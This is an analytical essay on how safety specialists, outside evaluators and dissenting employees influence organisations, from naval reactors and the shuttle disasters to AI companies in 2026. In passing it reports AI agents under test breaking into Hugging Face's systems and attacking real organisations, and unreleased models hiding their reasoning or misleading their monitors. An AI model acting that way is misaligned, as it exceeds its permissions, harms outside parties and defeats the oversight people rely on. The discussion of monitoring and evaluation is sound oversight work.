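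Juries are a more realistic test than naming faces because the stakes are high and there is a fact to establish. In a 1966 study of American criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times out of ten. When it did not win, the jury usually hung rather than siding with the minority. The first majority may often have been right, so the figure does not show that jurors ignored good arguments. But it is a reason to doubt that a determined quarter of a committee will normally get its way.

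Higher stakes can also help an old norm survive. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory study in which players' preferences gradually moved away from a norm, but anyone who abandoned it too early lost money. Groups often kept the norm after it had become harmful to them. They did better when members shared an understanding of the benefits of changing.

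In a company, the relevant group may be much smaller than the workforce. If 40 of 2,000 employees work on safety, they make up 2% of the staff, far below every threshold in Centola's experiment. But three of them on a release committee of eight would make up 38% of the people making the recommendation. A chief executive can still overrule the committee, and one adviser she trusts may influence her more than all the other employees. Employees can also threaten to leave, as some have in staff petitions, an option participants in these experiments did not have.

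Dissent can improve a decision even when the dissenters are wrong. Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler asked people in groups of six to find a shape hidden in more complicated figures. Two or four confederates picked out an easy figure and a difficult one. People who heard two confederates found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the confederates were right about the difficult one, while people who heard four were more likely to copy them. Carsten De Dreu and Michael West later studied about fifty work teams and found that minority dissent was associated with more innovation only where members took a real part in decisions. This is a correlation, so teams that were already good at handling new ideas may have tolerated more dissent.

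The best field evidence comes from an experiment that Elizabeth Paluck and colleagues (2016) ran in 56 New Jersey schools. In half of the schools, chosen at random, they encouraged a small group of students to campaign against bullying and other conflict. Over the following year, those schools recorded about 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict between students than the others. The effect was larger where the group included more of the students others paid most attention to, as expected under the averaging model.

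## Safety specialists with a post inside the organisation

A specialist whose signature the organisation needs can change a decision even if nobody agrees with her, whereas dissenters on a jury or in a school have to persuade others. A *safety authority* is a unit that must approve a hazardous operation before it goes ahead, such as the office that certifies a submarine to dive. Most safety posts carry less power. Some specialists can only advise, and others can delay a project until a manager overrules them. A specialist who relies on a project's manager for funds may also be unable to test the manager's claims.

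### Naval reactors and SUBSAFE

Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so neither fully controlled him. His office directed reactor design, paid the laboratories that developed the reactors, approved the operating procedures and trained the crews. Rickover interviewed the officers himself. His representatives at laboratories and shipyards reported directly to him, so a shipyard manager who was behind schedule could not order them to overlook a fault.

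Rickover's position depended on Congress as well as on his knowledge. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion to admiral, and he would have had to retire, but senators intervened and he was promoted in 1953. When he left, President Reagan signed an order preserving his office's powers, and Congress wrote them into law in 1984. The director now serves for eight years, holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and can take a dispute straight to the head of either. The office has its own deadlines because it has to deliver reactors, but fleet commanders cannot waive its rules to save time.

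The US Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Soviet submarines had several fatal ones, including those on K-19 in 1961 and K-431 in 1985. The comparison favours Rickover's methods, although the Soviet Union also rushed to build its early nuclear submarines.

Rickover's authority covered the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. In April 1963 the USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, and the Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed. Shipyard workers had earlier tested 145 of the joints and found about 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints would have been faulty, but the yard did not test the rest before the Thresher sailed. The flooding probably also shut down the reactor, which left the crew without the power to drive the submarine upwards. Rules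 that protected the reactor could endanger the submarine by delaying a restart, and Rickover's office later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor sooner.

Later that year the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that submarines can keep water out and surface after flooding. One official manages the money and the schedule, a separate technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a safety office checks the written evidence. The manager can choose among acceptable options but cannot approve an exception alone. Because SUBSAFE is based on the Navy's own orders, the Navy could weaken it without asking Congress.

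Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one at sea, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. This comparison overstates the programme's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 came after 1945, and SUBSAFE might not have prevented two of those, one of which followed a battery fire and the other a collision. Even so, at the postwar rate of three losses in 18 years, the Navy could have expected to lose about ten submarines in the next sixty years, rather than one.

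### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, but forecasters expected a night well below freezing. NASA's managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the vice-president for engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. The managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

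NASA managers later testified that they would not have launched against Thiokol's recommendation, so the company had something close to a veto. But that veto was held by Thiokol's managers, who were under pressure from an important customer. No NASA safety officer took part in the call.

The engineers also had to argue from poor charts, which showed damaged seals from both cold and warm flights but left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights. All four launches with seals colder than 65°F had shown damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was less than 1 in 200. A better chart might have won the argument. But if NASA had insisted on proof that the seals would work in the cold, the engineers'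 charts would have been enough to stop the launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. For years, engineers and managers had found that hot gas was damaging the seals, analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each time the shuttle came back. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Nobody had to break a rule, and Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted the risk on earlier flights. On the evening before the launch, NASA's managers expected numbers, and the engineers could offer little more than an informed worry.

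Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, put more weight on pressure from NASA. He testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening had to show that it was unsafe. Vaughan's account better explains why the shuttle was still flying with those seals in 1986. It is less convincing on why Thiokol's managers changed their minds within about half an hour, since they had received no new evidence.

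In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers decided they didn't need any. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members.

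The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that engineers had again been required to prove that there was a danger. It also found that NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Using Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models, the board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

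NASA strengthened its engineering and safety posts, but its administrator could still overrule the people who held them. Before a flight in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety voted against launching because of foam that might break off. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, partly because the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight ended safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since all 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one had ended safely too.

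### Ten people in an indifferent AI company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, describes a much weaker position in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines an AI company that talks about safety but does not take seriously the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Ten employees do take it seriously. They have some freedom to start projects, as people in young companies often do, but little political support.

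The ten specialists can keep working only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to dismiss them. Their measures therefore have to be cheap and require almost no effort from colleagues, because the company will drop anything that gets in other people's way. The team can use complicated methods as long as nobody outside it has to deal with them. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially. He also wants researchers elsewhere to prepare safety measures that such a team could adopt, since most of the people worried about misalignment would be outside the company.

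Readers of the essay disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. If the company had about 1,000 researchers and spent $10 billion a year on computing, an equal share would be 1%, or $100 million. Shlegeris suggested 3% ($300 million), after a colleague argued that the ten could justify some projects on commercial as well as safety grounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought 0.3% ($30 million) more likely, because other teams need more computing power and the company would value those teams' work more highly.

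Shah thought a team could do useful work with the smallest of these shares. His main objection was that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time, and any change to a working system might break it. He made a partial exception for reviewing employees' past use of the company's AI systems, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know. Shlegeris replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, which has unusually complicated products.

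Other readers pointed out that the company might keep information from the team, stop hiring people with safety concerns, or move its most advanced work to a small, trusted group. Several doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and the colleague who had argued for 3% agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill.

SUBSAFE is evidence for Shah's objection, because it creates a lot of work for other people. Shipyards have to document materials, welds and tests that they would otherwise take on trust, and a submarine may stay in port while they do it. Measures that require little work from others may still be worth having, and ten people who help colleagues find faults could gain some goodwill. But the ten would have real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, mostly over matters that nobody else cared about.

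### OpenAI's promise of computing power

One reader of Shlegeris's essay thought that even 3% was probably more than OpenAI had once promised its own safety researchers. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work. That amount was fixed, so its share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold.

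The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI did not publish figures that would confirm or refute this.

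The company had not said how much the team would receive each year, and nobody outside it could enforce the promise. Rickover's office had money from Congress, whereas the superalignment team had to ask executives who also needed chips for products. The team began with an influential leader in Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, but he lost his seat after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. That put the team's budget at risk, because it depended on his standing.

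In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who helped devise frontier safety policies, is joining it. The committee has more authority than the superalignment team did, but its members still depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong.

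### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting *embedded evaluators*, researchers who work inside a company but are employed by another organisation. METR had tested models for both companies for years, but a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes those tests as informal pilots and says METR had no formal agreements guaranteeing access.

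Interest in such posts grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood investigate. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. In September Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman responded by promising evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

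Anthropic's arrangement is the more generous. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six work separately from the rest of METR, and that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

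OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations in November. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

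The table compares four arrangements. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* is the source for the details of the summer pilot. The details for Apollo and Transluce come from the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes many of the terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with access like that of employees, except to customer data, legal advice and, by default, model designs | No veto; Anthropic can cut narrow categories of information, and METR can criticise the cuts |
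| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, accompanied on site, with access to code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; they could not independently reveal what OpenAI had cut |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports; OpenAI can cut confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions |
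| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks with selected models, tests and staff | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Although the pilot was limited, the two researchers found several weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had corrected all the flaws that affected safeguards in use, though METR and Redwood had not checked the corrections.

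Limited access is a bigger problem when evaluators want to know how a company behaves. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, and none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If Apollo learns something in conversation that it cannot establish independently, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may report that OpenAI refused to do so. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company often approves the members of the assessors' teams.

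OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a first trial, but the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz makes the more serious objection that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. SUBSAFE's safety office performs this kind of check on shipyards.

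Evaluators who have no veto can still gain some influence by publishing their findings. On 5 November 2026, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, contrary to the company's assessment. A company finds it harder to ignore its own thresholds when a credible outsider can say publicly that its models may have crossed them.

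Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, however. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies to speed up. He may be right on both points, but the facts that best show how fast AI research is accelerating will often be the ones competitors most want to know, so the same conflict is likely to recur. The assessment began before the six embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their work, so they may be able to publish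 more.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank has to let its examiners in, and the regulator can act on what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, none of whom can delay a release. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that both companies signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

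Evaluators therefore have to think about whether a company will invite them back. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

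## Refusing, leaving and speaking out

Embedded evaluators can publish what they find, but a company can go on building models without them. It still needs its researchers, who can therefore put pressure on it by withholding their work. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses of a dissatisfied member of an organisation, leaving (*exit*) and objecting from within (*voice*). A nurse who thinks her hospital is unsafe can resign or complain to its director. She can also refuse to work on one ward, withholding part of her work while keeping her job.

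Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the competition helped keep them bad. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain effectively. The managers could ignore the lost business because the state covered their losses. Leaving puts pressure on an organisation only if the organisation suffers from it, and it can remove the people whose objections would have been most useful. Hirschman thought loyalty mattered because it keeps people there long enough to object.

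### When an employer gives in

An employer has reason to yield when the expected cost of losing people exceeds the cost of conceding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company has 200 researchers and some of them want it to give up a contract that would earn $150 million. The cost of replacing a researcher includes the work lost before a successor becomes as useful.

| Cost of replacing one researcher | 2% leave (4 people) | 10% leave (20 people) | 30% leave (60 people) | Company should concede above |
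|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $200 million | $600 million | 7.5% |
| $3 million | $12 million | $60 million | $180 million | 25% |
| $1 million | $4 million | $20 million | $60 million | 75% |

Twenty researchers can get a company to drop a contract if they are very hard to replace, but the company can lose 60 who are easy to replace and still be better off keeping the contract.

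The company also has to guess how many researchers would actually leave. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the 20 hard-to-replace researchers will leave, the expected cost falls to $100 million and it should refuse. A signature on a petition is therefore much less persuasive than a job offer from a competitor. The company may also fear that one concession will lead to more demands. It may dismiss a few organisers to frighten the others, although this could anger enough people to make the threat more credible.

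Being hard to replace gives a researcher leverage only if the employer values the work. A company that cares little about safety may be glad to lose a safety specialist, even one it could never replace. This was one of the difficulties facing Buck Shlegeris's ten people.

### Google, OpenAI and the right to warn

In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it promised not to design AI for weapons.

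The protest is the most likely reason Google conceded, since the company had defended the work until then and no new law or accident had changed its situation. But the contract was small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, so conceding cost Google little money. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

Protesters at Google did much worse in April 2024. They occupied offices to oppose Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, worth about $1.2 billion. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. The bargaining model explains the difference fairly well, because the contract was far larger, the protesters were fewer and the company had been cutting jobs. However, the tactics also differed. Google said it had dismissed people for disrupting work, a reason it could not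 have given for dismissing people who signed a letter.

Employees used the most successful threat to leave an AI company to overrule the board that was supposed to check its leaders, and the threat did nothing to promote caution. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The board agreed to reinstate Altman less than a week after removing him. Investors were also pressing for his return, and employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a high valuation. But the directors ran a non-profit and could have refused the investors, whereas they could not have run OpenAI with almost no staff.

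In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote a letter warning that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They wanted the companies to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticising them over risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

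The letter's effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI had already begun to abandon its most restrictive exit agreements in May, after a journalist revealed that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign. In 2025 California's SB 53 gave some protection to employees who work on catastrophic risks and required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. This resembled one of the letter's requests, but legislators had many other reasons to protect whistleblowers. None of the signatories had threatened to withhold work the companies needed, so any influence they had came through publicity.

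### The July letter

By 2026 the best AI researchers were in a much stronger position. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff had raised the largest pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their top researchers.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control them, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". Such tools might include ways to check whether a rival had slowed down.

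The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Nor did they threaten to leave or refuse any work. This made the letter easy to sign for people who disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to slow the race down to survive, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred planning to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

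An early copy lists 1,171 names, and the total later passed 1,300. The names include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that so much agreement among staff of rival companies was striking.

The petition is weak evidence that staff can force their employers to do anything. It posed little threat to any chief executive who signed it, and it asked for government action, which would spare each company from having to slow down alone. Its main achievement was to show thousands of people that their colleagues and competitors shared their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. Employees who would speak up only if others did could now see that others might.

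OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, which probably made people more willing to sign the letter. Its central argument concerns automated research and would have made sense without the break-in. The non-profit groups Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise the letter, so even this was not purely the work of employees. President Trump later dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

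### Coxon's resignation and the staff coalition

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

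Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. One important difference this time, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), is that people still working at Anthropic publicly supported the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. It is hard for a company to dismiss a departing researcher as bitter or badly informed when two of its own team leaders agree with him.

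In a *New York Times* report reprinted by The Irish Times, about a dozen employees of several companies described the discussions that then took place in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged executives to pause development. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also went public with their fears. Two days after Coxon's announcement, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

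The coalition addresses a weakness of individual protest. In the invented example above, 20 researchers can win together, but any one of them acting alone would lose a job and change nothing. A trusted group could let them commit jointly. But the coalition had only just been announced and had not yet shown that it could organise a refusal.

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. The timing suggests that Coxon influenced them, though she probably affected when and how plainly they spoke more than what they believed. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and both companies had paused some training after their models attacked real organisations during tests. The companies also had reasons to resist slowing down, since both were planning to sell shares to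 the public, feared that an agreement might break competition law, and worried about Chinese rivals.

The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to Coxon's influence. He said such incidents had increased his fears, and he called METR's report on that one a "holy s—" moment. The incidents gave politicians and reporters something concrete to connect with his warning. Far fewer people would have listened if he had resigned with the same words a year earlier.

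### Brockman's donation

At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI. Some of the company's researchers had openly criticised the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and begins its account on 1 June, when the company's chief strategy officer showed staff a preview of a post about AI policy. The dispute started before the Hugging Face break-in, which is good evidence that employees were pressing the company for their own reasons.

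Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. OpenAI acknowledged the internal debate but said its positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash. Once they expected some regulation, they had more to gain by shaping it than by opposing it.

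In a roughly comparable case, Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, according to a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz treats the withdrawal as a sign that opposing regulation had become less attractive politically. If so, the same change could have made Brockman's decision easier. The case for staff influence is still stronger at OpenAI than in most of these episodes, because employees objected to a specific payment that the company's president wanted to make, and he did not make it. The concession was also small, since Brockman kept $25 million and OpenAI did not have to delay a model.

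Washington officials have found it harder to negotiate with companies whose researchers can change the outcome. A chief executive who cannot be sure that the staff will accept an agreement is less useful to negotiate with, even for officials who want more safety. One source close to the administration told Curi that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. Anthropic's researchers had also complicated the company's attempts to settle a dispute with the Pentagon.

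### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A day after the news about Brockman, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. All three wanted the company to keep its models' written reasoning visible so people could monitor it.

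The dispute began with a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation and suspected that employees had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help examine the break-in. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security officers asked to see the three researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

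OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's claim that it investigated thoroughly first. The company also told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published the evidence.

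The researchers and Greenblatt deny any leak, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that each researcher described a different reason for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove almost a year earlier. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later said the access itself was not the problem.

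Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the explanations were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the dismissals were simultaneous. The leak inquiry is a less sinister explanation for the timing. A company may legitimately investigate a leak about its most secret designs, and staff who discuss sensitive work in self-deleting messages make that harder. Different people can also break different rules, so neither the timing nor the varied reasons prove that the explanations were pretexts. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, used a leak inquiry to remove critics, or did some of both.

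The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders, in which they wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone in the company who can investigate it. The law does not clearly cover disagreements about model design or METR's access.

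The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. In November, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on limited terms. Public criticism may have helped to preserve the relationship, but OpenAI had promised closer access before the dismissals and said in October that new collaborations were coming.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been privately discussing with congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.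 Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court to allow it. Independent evaluators would check the companies, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. States would lose some of their power over disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

A Republican and a Democrat in the House had already introduced the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Wiblin added that a court order would expire after 45 days, when the government would have to prove its case again. He suggested also letting state attorneys general go to the court, so that public safety would not depend on one official in Washington.

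Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with offering more than its competitors had, though he agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock pointed out that even a person who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That fear justifies some protection against abuse, but it is a weaker reason for taking powers away from the states, which could act when the federal government would not.

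Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the wording on state laws. He promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators. He defended the general approach, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Amodei later conceded in a reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the company could have handled the draft better. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

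Outside critics are the most likely cause of the promised revision. They publicly attacked specific clauses, and Cimino responded to several of the same clauses within a weekend. Mowshowitz had publicised the draft partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions, and Wiblin urged them to object. Employees may well have done so privately, but no published account shows that they changed the text. Wiblin also complained that the private circulation had made it hard for insiders to object at all. A leak to a newspaper gave employees the chance to use their leverage, which they cannot do against a proposal they have never heard of.

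Some of the pressure came from people who did not want a stronger law. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). In early November the draft was still one of several competing proposals, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes, so even a complete rewrite might not affect the law.

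### The warnings in November

In November more than two dozen people told Axios about their fears over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some of the employees thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

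These employees were asking for a far larger concession than Brockman's. An AI company that stops training may lose its lead, its customers and much of its value to shareholders. In the bargaining model, it would make sense for the company to agree only if many more researchers threatened to leave. There is no sign in the published accounts that a large group had made such a threat.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could strengthen security. Staff pressure may have contributed to these decisions, and so may the summer's incidents, the threat of legislation and the companies' own test results. Those results had alarmed the employees, and executives who saw them could have reached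 some of the same conclusions without any protest.

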